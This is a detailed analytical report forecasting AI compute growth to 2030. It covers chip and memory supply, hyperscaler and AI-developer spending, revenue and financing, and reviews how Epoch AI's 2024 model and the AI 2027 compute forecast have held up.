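Stockpiled memory may have supported much of Huawei's output in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before US controls on HBM took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that would have been enough for 1.75 million chips, more than two years of output even at SemiAnalysis's high estimate of 805,000 a year. Huawei's newer 910C uses eight stacks, which would halve the number of chips, and Huawei was not the only Chinese buyer. Once the stockpile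 runs out, Huawei's output will depend on how much HBM Chinese companies can make, even if Chinese factories can produce more processor dies.

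## Company accounts: yearly spending on chips and whether it can keep growing

Factories will keep adding capacity only if customers can pay for the output, and most of the money so far has come from a few technology companies. Public companies have to publish what they spend, so past spending is better documented than chips or power. These accounts are less useful for predicting spending in 2030, because companies rarely give guidance beyond the next year.

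### What the largest companies spend

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex) at $97 billion in 2020, $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure must be partly an estimate because the year isn't over.

Other totals for 2026 are somewhat lower. According to TNW (2026), analysts' average forecast rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, which is about 75% more than 2025 spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion, but attributed the cut to other companies delivering capacity late.

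These totals differ in scope. FactSet (2026) includes Oracle but reports a lower total, just over $690 billion, partly because it uses fiscal years, and Oracle's and Microsoft's end in the middle of the calendar year. Some totals include finance leases (long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases), while others count only cash paid. Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only 65% of that spending in the third quarter.

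Capex also leaves out some spending on AI data centres. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Outside investors own the other 80%, and their share of the cost may never appear in Meta's capex.

Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI by all buyers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, double its share before the boom.

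### How much of the money buys accelerators

Google said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar split for a typical one-gigawatt AI site, which costs $38 billion up front. Servers make up 60% of the site's total cost of ownership, which includes running costs. At Google's ratio, $1 trillion of AI capex would include about $650 billion of servers and networking equipment.

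The sellers' accounts roughly agree. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, an annual rate of about $430 billion. Broadcom's forecast for 2027 implies AI chip sales of nearly $60 billion in 2026. That leaves about $160 billion for AMD, the smaller chip designers and the companies that assemble servers and supply storage.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year, faster than the hyperscalers' capex. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) splits this revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other customers, whose purchases nearly tripled. Those figures imply that sales to hyperscalers rose about 71%, in line with their capex. The other customers include specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rent chips to Meta and to AI developers. Hyperscaler capex alone therefore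 understates the growth in chip spending.

Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion next quarter, 12% more than in the latest one. But next quarter is a week longer, so weekly sales would rise only 4%. This could be the start of a slowdown, though the company's longer-term forecasts don't suggest one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company raised its growth forecast to 75% for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. Nvidia has also increased its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, which equals more than three years of production costs at the current rate.

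### From money to computing

Chips improve each year, so computing grows faster than spending:

**growth in computing bought = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar**

Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. With spending growing 70% a year, the amount of computing companies buy multiplies by about 2.2 each year (1.7 × 1.3). Somala estimates that computing per dollar improves by 49% a year, which would match the 2.5-fold annual growth in recent chip sales. But that estimate is based on a short period, so 30% is a safer assumption for 2030.

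Some evidence from 2026 suggests that chips' value for money is improving more slowly. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75% to 71–72% next quarter, so its costs are rising faster than its prices. Expensive memory is a likely reason.

Nvidia's revenue grew 110% over the past year. If the computing power it sold grew 2.5-fold, like the whole market's, then computing power per dollar rose only 19%. If computing power per dollar instead rose 30%, the computing power Nvidia sold grew 2.7-fold, faster than the recent trend.

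### Extending the trend to 2030

Growth of 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2026 leads to more than $8 trillion in 2030:

| Year | AI capex growing 70% a year | Share of gross world product | Analysts' forecast, hyperscalers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.9% | $0.8 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 1.5% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 2.4% | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 3.9% | $1.1 trillion |
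| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 6.2% | $1.2 trillion |

(The shares assume a world product of $110 trillion in 2026 that grows 5% a year in money terms. The forecasts are Vanguard's.)

The 2030 figure is about a quarter of the US economy today. Spending that much is possible, but it would be very hard to justify unless AI were already adding trillions of dollars a year to the economy.

Analysts expect spending to grow very little after 2027, but their recent forecasts have been far too low. They raised their 2026 figure by half in six months. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. Amazon and Google have promised large increases without giving numbers.

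Even flat spending would buy more computing each year if computing per dollar keeps improving. Suppose designers sell 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, AI spending then grows in line with the analysts' forecasts, and computing per dollar improves 30% a year. Sales would reach about 55 million in 2027, 78 million in 2028 and 93 million in 2029. The world's stock would be about 277 million at the end of 2029, well above the 167 million on the slower chip path. A developer with a fifth of that stock would have about 55 million, while the benchmark run needs almost 20 million.

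### The leading developers' shrinking headroom

The leading developers have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's computing. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI explained why that can't last, estimating OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI computing at the end of that year at 15–20%. They can still take much more from other users, but not indefinitely.

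He illustrates this with two companies that start with 20% of the world's computing. They quadruple their computing each year, as OpenAI did in 2025, while the world's stock triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

**20% × (4 ÷ 3)^2.5 ≈ 41%**

The two companies' share of the world's stock doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the world's stock grew more slowly, at the 2.6-fold rate Epoch AI measured in the year to mid-2026, they would reach 80% in just over three years. Room to grow would also run out sooner if four or five developers were growing this fast instead of two.

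Once their share stops rising, the developers can quadruple their computing only if the world's stock quadruples too. Better chips would provide part of that growth, and higher spending would have to provide the rest:

**4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1 times as much spending each year**

If chips improve 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7 times a year. You says only that capital spending would have to more than double annually. He starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. From that base, growth of 2.7 to 3.1 times a year would bring spending to $19–29 trillion in 2030, between a seventh and a fifth of gross world product.

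The first year of the change would be even harder. If the world's stock had just grown 2.5-fold to 100 million, sales over the past year would have been 60 million. To quadruple the stock the next year, designers would have to sell 300 million, five times as many.

Progress need not stop when yearly spending on chips levels off. Chips would keep improving, and flat spending could still add to the stock of chips for years. Developers could also use a larger share of their computing power for one training run, though only up to a point.

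The timing is less certain than the arithmetic, because the fourfold growth comes mostly from two years of OpenAI's figures and OpenAI already expects to slow down. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold. Taking over computing that other companies use can also be expensive, because long-term contracts cover much of it. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

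### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Anthropic's spending overstates how much computing it gained. It spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter bill, on computing under short-term contracts, which the company says costs "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. That spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Anthropic was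 willing to pay extra for computing it could use immediately, which suggests that supply limited it more than money did.

The company has signed contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Rijo says the payments run over about two decades. That would average $45 billion a year, only slightly above the current bill, though the payments will probably be uneven.

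Anthropic also has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56–63 billion before fees, enough for about a year and a half of computing at the third-quarter rate.

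OpenAI's long-term spending plan implies that its computing will grow much more slowly than it has recently. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company intends to spend around $600 billion on chips and data centres through the end of the decade. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and spending is $50 billion in the first year, spending would grow about 45% a year on average. With chips improving 30% a year, OpenAI's computing would then grow 1.9-fold a year, less than half its recent rate. The forum post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* also found that OpenAI's internal projections for 2025 to 2030 were well below the historical trend.

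### Revenue

The developers' revenue has grown about as fast as their bills. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share.

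Anthropic's revenue growth may now be slowing. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, after rising 144% in the second, though growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Forkast, citing Bloomberg, reports second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, an annual rate of $27 billion against a computing budget of $50 billion. OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue that quarter, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

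You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, a fifth of AI capex. If the market tripled each year from 2026 while capex grew 70% a year, the market would reach $5.4 trillion in 2029 and overtake capex. If the market only doubled each year, it would reach $1.6 trillion, a third of capex. Spending can stay on its trend through 2029 only if revenue growth remains exceptional or investors are willing to wait much longer for a return.

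### How hyperscalers fund the build-out

Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses generate before investment. Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from spring 2023 to early 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow grew about 23%. If those trends continue, capital spending will exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

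The crossing date varies by company. Oracle had already crossed, Amazon was about to, and Alphabet and Meta would follow in 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. Starting the data at a different date moves the estimated combined crossing by about a quarter, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by a quarter.

Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more on capex in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Google and Meta did so sooner than the trend implied. Google's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a European Commission fine and to stocking up on TPU systems for sale. Over the previous 12 months, the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capex, 70% less than a year earlier.

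The five companies have already turned to outside money. Scenarica's *The Crossover* cites Bank of America's finding that they issued $121 billion of US bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Morgan Stanley expects $570 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Alphabet has also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a chip or building over its useful life.

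Borrowing can't close the gap between the hyperscalers' capex and cash flow indefinitely. If both are about $777 billion in 2026, cash flow that keeps growing 23% a year would reach about $1.8 trillion in 2030, while capex growing 70% a year would reach $6.5 trillion. The companies would need $4.7 trillion of outside money in that year alone, about eight times Morgan Stanley's forecast for all AI-related bonds in 2026.

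Cash flow of $1.8 trillion would easily cover the $1.2 trillion that analysts expect hyperscalers to spend in 2030. If hyperscalers spent all their cash flow and borrowed nothing, their capital spending would grow 23% a year, and the amount of computing they buy would grow about 1.6-fold a year.

### Can financing keep up?

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

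The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the machines if it defaults. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest protected portion pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also the last to be repaid.

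Separate companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Broadcom and its financial partners want to repeat the TPU arrangement for more than 20 GW of systems by 2028. At that arrangement's cost per gigawatt, these systems could require up to $690 billion.

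This is good evidence that a fast-growing developer can borrow far more than its current revenue would normally support, but weaker evidence about deals ten times as large. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would have to cover losses just as it lost a major customer. The machines might also sell for little, because a downturn that caused the default would probably reduce demand for them too. As more deals depend on guarantees from a few suppliers, those guarantees become less reassuring.

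The Information has published the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and McKinsey's projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, and says total investment could approach $7 trillion. The article introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three cloud companies that need outside money themselves. That total is only about 30% more than the $5.4 trillion that analysts expect hyperscalers to spend from 2026 to 2030.

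A stronger argument concerns returns. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which an investor borrows to buy a business and relies on its earnings to repay the debt. A buyout can fail if the business earns too little, interest rates rise or the earnings arrive too late. Similarly, S&P Global (2026) says investment booms turn when the next project no longer earns more than its financing costs. Money could therefore run short suddenly, even though lenders are eager today. The growth rates give some reason for concern, since Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) calculates that capex at the four largest spenders would rise by 80% in 2026 and revenue by about 15.5%.

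Some of Dubach's evidence is already out of date. In February 2026, Dubach put AI revenue at $50–100 billion, but the market has since grown to nearly $200 billion. Dubach also warned that the falling cost of running models could make existing chips obsolete before they had paid for themselves, but GPU rental prices rose in 2026. Together with Anthropic's premium for short-term computing and Microsoft's late deliveries, this suggests that hardware and sites are still scarcer than money. That could change by 2028, when 70% growth would require spending almost $3 trillion a year.

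### What the benchmark run would cost

A developer could afford the benchmark run even if the industry's spending fell well below its trend. The run would need 4 to 8 GW of power at one site or several linked ones, which would cost $150–300 billion to build at $38 billion per gigawatt. A 200-day run would use about 11% of the equipment's five-year life, so its share of that cost would be roughly $17–33 billion, plus financing costs and the cloud company's profit.

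Final training runs have typically taken an eighth of a developer's computing. If that holds, the developer would need a total computing budget of about $135–270 billion a year. OpenAI's reported plan would put its budget within that range, at about $220 billion in 2030 if spending grows steadily. OpenAI would need roughly eight times its second-quarter revenue rate to cover that without outside money.

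## Models that set a ceiling on training runs in 2030

Chips, power, sites and money each limit the size of a training run, and the tightest limit sets the maximum. Epoch AI's August 2024 study was the first full attempt to compare such limits. It estimated the largest run that power, chip production, training data and the delays inside a cluster would each allow by 2030, and treated the decision to invest as a separate question.

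Most of the inputs were uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each a low, middle and high value, turned those values into a probability distribution, and sampled repeatedly from all the distributions together. Its published ranges cover the middle 80% of the results.

### The 2024 estimate for power

Epoch AI started with American data centres of every kind. They drew a little over 20 GW on average, which is about half of their rated capacity, so it put the capacity at 40 GW. At 15% growth a year, that would become 90 GW by 2030. AI had only 3 GW of it at the end of 2023. Epoch AI assumed that the other 37 GW would grow 8% a year, to 60 GW, and gave AI the remainder:

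**90 GW − 60 GW = 30 GW**

Several companies would share those 30 GW. Google seemed to have the most AI chips, perhaps 33% of the total, and Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would have the same share of the power. It also assumed that a developer could put 80% of its capacity into training. It reasoned that developers should use about as much computing to serve a model as to train it. If training grows fourfold a year, then in 2030 serving the 2029 model takes one unit of computing and training its successor takes four, or 80% of the total.

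**30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW**

A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW by the same study's estimate. It would use about 5,000 times as much compute as the Llama 3.1 405B run, whose cluster needed 27 MW. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24.

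The 8 GW estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's range was 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP. One reason is that AI's 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers. If American data centres grew 10% a year instead of 15%, only 11 GW would be left for AI, and at 20% there would be 59 GW. The estimate also included only the growth that utilities and analysts already expected, leaving out new power plants that a determined developer might pay for.

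These estimates all assume a training run spread over many sites. Epoch AI expected a single campus to have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, enough for a run of 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP.

### The 2024 estimate for chips

For chips, Epoch AI assumed that production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster than one made a year earlier. It added up the output to 2030 and took the same 26% (33% × 80%) of the total as the amount one run could use.

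The middle result was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ FLOP. If 100 million is 26% of the world's chips, the world has about 385 million, which is between the 167 million and 780 million that the slower and faster growth paths give for the end of 2029. (This is not the 100 million that the study gives as the world total needed for the benchmark run.)

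Epoch AI also worked out an extreme case in which TSMC devotes all its capacity at 5 nm and finer to AI chips. The largest run would then be 10³⁰ to 2×10³¹ FLOP.

### How the limits combine

Epoch AI found training data and latency less restrictive. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough at the usual 20 tokens per parameter for a run of about 8×10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than the benchmark. Images and video could triple the data supply, allowing runs about ten times as large, because the size of a run grows with the square of its data. Epoch's full range for the data limit was 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP. Models can also generate training data, though producing enough for a whole run might take as much computing as the run itself. Latency limits the size of a run because some training steps must happen in order. Chips must finish one batch before they start the next, and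 within a batch they pass results from layer to layer, which takes a few hundred microseconds per layer. Over nine months, these delays would cap a run at 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, at least 15 times the benchmark.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (80% range) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Power has the lowest range of ceilings. Its geometric midpoint is 2×10²⁹ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's overall estimate. The historical trend of fourfold growth a year happens to lead to the same number. Epoch AI concluded that the trend could just barely continue to 2030.

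Epoch AI called a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP "likely" to be feasible, which seems generous. If that figure is near the middle of the range for power, close to half of the simulated futures fell short of it. But Epoch AI thought power would be easier to expand than chip production. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, and the energy industry is less concentrated than chipmaking.

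Epoch AI's model appears to link run length to power and chip supply in the wrong direction. Epoch AI reasoned that developers short of power or chips would train for longer, but its published table gives run length a positive correlation with growth in both, so the longest runs would tend to occur when supplies are most plentiful. If the model uses those values, its ranges are somewhat too wide.

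### How the 2024 inputs have held up

| Input | 2024 study | Record by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power capacity for AI, end of 2025 | 6.5 GW, on the path to 30 GW | about 22 GW for all chips sold | Far too low |
| Growth in computing power sold | 1.9–2.9× a year | 2.5× a year since 2024 | About right |
| Largest developer's share of chips | 33% | about 11% | Far too high |
| Share of its chips available for one run | 80% | about 50% if research gets nothing else | Too high |
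| Growth in computing per watt | 1.28× a year | about 1.4× a year | Slightly low |
| Largest campus by 2030 | 1–5 GW | 1.0 GW in early November 2026, 2.3 GW due in 2028 (IT power) | About right |

The largest forecasting error is in power for AI. On the faster chip path, the United States would have passed 30 GW during 2026, more than three years early. The size of the error is less certain than its direction, because the 22 GW estimate is based on chip sales and a generous allowance for supporting equipment. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI put American AI capacity at only about 5 GW. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by then needed "over 10 gigawatts", which probably leaves out much of the equipment around the chips. Even so, 72% of 10 GW is 7.2 GW, more than the 2024 path allowed.

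Chip output has grown at a rate inside the predicted range and a little above its middle.

The 33% share was too high mainly because it measured what a company owns, not what its AI developers use. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but they rent much of it out. Google owned about a quarter of the total, while its frontier lab used perhaps a tenth. OpenAI had about 11%. Including the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers would raise OpenAI's share by about a quarter, according to Epoch AI, but OpenAI doesn't control those chips and couldn't train on them.

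The 80% was too high for a different reason. It rested on the assumption that developers use chips only to serve users or train new models, not to run experiments. Even all of OpenAI's research computing was only about half of its total computing in 2025.

Epoch AI's guess about campuses looks accurate so far. In early November 2026, Epoch AI listed the five largest sites by planned capacity, all due by 2028: Fairwater Wisconsin (2,263 MW), New Carlisle (1,925 MW), Stargate New Mexico (1,750 MW), Hyperion (1,632 MW) and Colossus 2 (1,531 MW). Together they would have 9.1 GW of IT power, more than the benchmark run needs, but they serve rival developers.

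Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 8 GW has held up better than the assumptions behind it because the errors in those assumptions partly cancel. A developer with 11% of the world's chips that devoted half of them to one run would use 5.5% of the total, about a fifth of the share Epoch AI assumed. But the world's AI capacity at the end of 2029 would be 65 GW on the slower chip path and 305 GW on the faster one. A 5.5% share would therefore be 3.6 to 17 GW, a range that includes the original estimate.

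### The same calculation with current inputs

A 200-day run at 40% utilisation, in 16-bit arithmetic, would need:

**2×10²⁹ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 17.28 million seconds) ≈ 29 million H100-equivalents**

In 8-bit arithmetic it would need half as many, about 14.5 million. Epoch AI's figure of "almost 20 million" assumed 8-bit arithmetic and a run of about six months, but a footnote gives 16 million for the same assumptions.

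To finish in 2030, the run has to start with roughly the chips that exist at the end of 2029. On the faster path, 29 million is about 4% of the world's stock, and on the slower path it is 17%. A middle case is 277 million H100-equivalents, the stock that would result if AI spending followed analysts' forecasts for the hyperscalers. Whether the run fits depends on how much of the stock one developer can devote to it:

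| Share of the world's chips in one run | Slow growth (167 million) | Middle (277 million) | Fast growth (780 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4 million: no | 7 million: no | 20 million: 8-bit only |
| 5.5% | 9 million: no | 15 million: 8-bit only | 43 million: yes |
| 11% | 18 million: 8-bit only | 30 million: yes | 86 million: yes |
| 26% | 43 million: yes | 72 million: yes | 203 million: yes |

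The 2.5% share assumes a developer that has 11% of the world's chips and follows past practice. Final runs have taken about an eighth of a developer's computing over a year, so fitting one into 200 days takes 23% of its chips. The 5.5% share is all of that developer's research computing, and the 11% share is every chip it has, which would leave none to serve its users. The 26% share is Epoch AI's 2024 assumption, and no developer is close to it.

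At 5.5%, the largest possible 8-bit run would be about 1.3×10²⁹ FLOP on the slower path, 2.1×10²⁹ in the middle case and 5.9×10²⁹ on the faster path. Even the slower path would allow a run nearly two-thirds the size of the benchmark, and the full run could start about ten months later if the stock kept growing at the same rate.

Power follows from the chip count. The chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. If that falls in line with a 40% yearly gain in efficiency, it will be about 0.39 kilowatts at the end of 2029. The run would then need 5.7 GW in 8-bit arithmetic or 11 GW in 16-bit. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the developer's share at 5.5%:

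| Assumption | H100-equivalents needed | Power | Growth paths on which it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 200 days, 40% utilisation | 14.5 million | 5.7 GW | Middle and fast |
| 260 days | 11 million | 4.3 GW | Middle and fast |
| Efficiency gains of 26% a year | 14.5 million | 8.6 GW | Middle and fast |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 29 million | 11 GW | Fast only |
| 21% utilisation | 28 million | 11 GW | Fast only |
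| 100 days | 29 million | 11 GW | Fast only |
| 60 days | 48 million | 19 GW | None |

The result depends most on run length. A 60-day run is infeasible even with fast growth, although several frontier models have taken only two or three months to train. Any two of the changes that each double the chips needed, such as 16-bit arithmetic and a 100-day run, also make the run infeasible on every growth path. In the middle case, supply is barely sufficient, and it falls just short if the chips sold in the last quarter of 2029 are not yet installed when the run begins.

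These tables assume that every chip has power. For 14.5 million H100-equivalents to be 5.5% of the world's total, that total must be about 263 million, which would draw roughly 100 GW. That is a little over three times the capacity needed for all the chips sold by the end of 2025. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI thought that more than 100 GW was plausible by 2030.

A developer that used half its capacity for the run would need a total of about 11 GW. OpenAI forecasts about that much for 2027, and third parties cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026. Those plans could be delayed by a year or two and still provide enough power for 2030. But the power would be spread over many sites. Fairwater Wisconsin, with perhaps 4.7 million H100-equivalents, could do only about 6.5×10²⁸ FLOP on its own in 200 days of 8-bit training.

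### Extending the trends instead

*AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published by Epoch AI in September 2025, takes a simpler approach. It assumes that each trend will continue unless there is a clear reason for it to stop, then looks for such reasons. Training computation has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and at that rate would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. A run of that size would need a cluster costing around $200 billion and would draw about 10 GW.

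*AI in 2030* projects half the computation that the 2024 study did, but more than 1.5 times the power. The estimates differ because the 2024 study calculated power from the size of the run and expected gains in efficiency, while *AI in 2030* extended the historical growth in power of 2.1 times a year. The 2024 method depends more on assumptions about 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs. Extending the trend avoids those assumptions but builds in past practices, including short runs.

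The headline of *AI in 2030* is also imprecise. It describes the 2030 models as using 1,000 times the computing of today's largest, but 10²⁹ FLOP is only 200 times the computing used to train Grok 4. A thousand times would be 5×10²⁹ FLOP, which is possible only near the top of the range calculated above.

Its starting point for electricity was too low, as was the 2024 study's. It assumed AI data centres used about 10 TWh in 2023. Doubling that each year, as its high case does, gives 40 TWh for 2025. The IEA's projections imply about 150 TWh for that year, and the chip count implies 112 TWh.

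According to Epoch AI, a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed computing in 2025. This matches the share in the first row of the table of shares, and on the faster path the benchmark run would take a smaller share in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI concludes that runs have room to grow faster than the stock of installed computing, which it expected to grow by a factor of 2.3 a year. But if the computation in a run grew by a factor of 4.5 a year and runs stopped getting longer, a run's share of the stock would nearly double each year, so the room would last only a few years.

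### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the computing forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. It estimates the world's chip supply from packaging, memory and wafers. Packaging and memory would let chip output grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, better chips would add a further factor of 1.35, and the stock would reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

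| End of year | Dean's forecast or estimate | Epoch AI's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 50 million if growth stays at 2.5× |
| 2027 | 100 million | 125 million if growth stays at 2.5× |

The forecast has held up well and was, if anything, too low. Assuming steady growth between its 2025 and 2026 figures, it gives 27 million for mid-2026, while the count implies 31 million. But the chips needed far more money and power than Dean expected. Dean forecast $600 billion of AI data-centre spending in 2026, but the actual annual rate is approaching $1 trillion. Dean's forecast of 15 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025 was half of what Epoch AI's later method gives.

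Dean's forecast of training runs has no such support. Dean expected a leading company to finish a run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026 and one of 2×10²⁸ by March 2027. Grok 4, still the largest publicly known run, is an eighth the size of the first. Undisclosed runs may explain part of the gap, but more likely Dean was wrong to assume that training runs would get 40% of the leading company's computing. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 took about a tenth of its research computing, and so an even smaller share of its total. Epoch AI's figure of 80% was also too high. Both forecasts were much more accurate about chips than about how developers would use them.

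Dean's forecast ended in 2027, but he expected wafer shortages to slow growth in chip output after that, from a factor of 1.65 a year to 1.25. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the stock would be about 370 million at the end of 2029. A developer could then put 5.5% of the stock, or 20 million, into one run, which would be enough for the benchmark in 8-bit arithmetic. The evidence on wafers suggests that the slowdown would come later than Dean expected, and perhaps not before 2030.

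Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the projection to 2031 and divides it by region. It draws heavily on Dean's work, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### Longer lead times

Some analysts expect longer lead times, which none of these models includes, to slow growth. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Second and Ho (2025) argue that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and seeing what it earns.

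| Investment in computing | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for a major factory upgrade | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

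Long lead times matter because investors don't know what a much larger model will earn. Second and Ho expect them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase rather than a thousandfold one, then wait for the results before deciding on the next. Growth slows as each round takes longer. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of computing around 2030, but the article projects about 2035 instead.

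The five-year delay is longer than the article's basic rule implies. In one passage, the rule is about a year of delay per tenfold increase in computing. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing, so reaching $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases and should add less than two years. The article gets the rest by letting delays from successive rounds accumulate. It also states the rule inconsistently, giving eight months per tenfold increase in another passage and describing four months as plausible.

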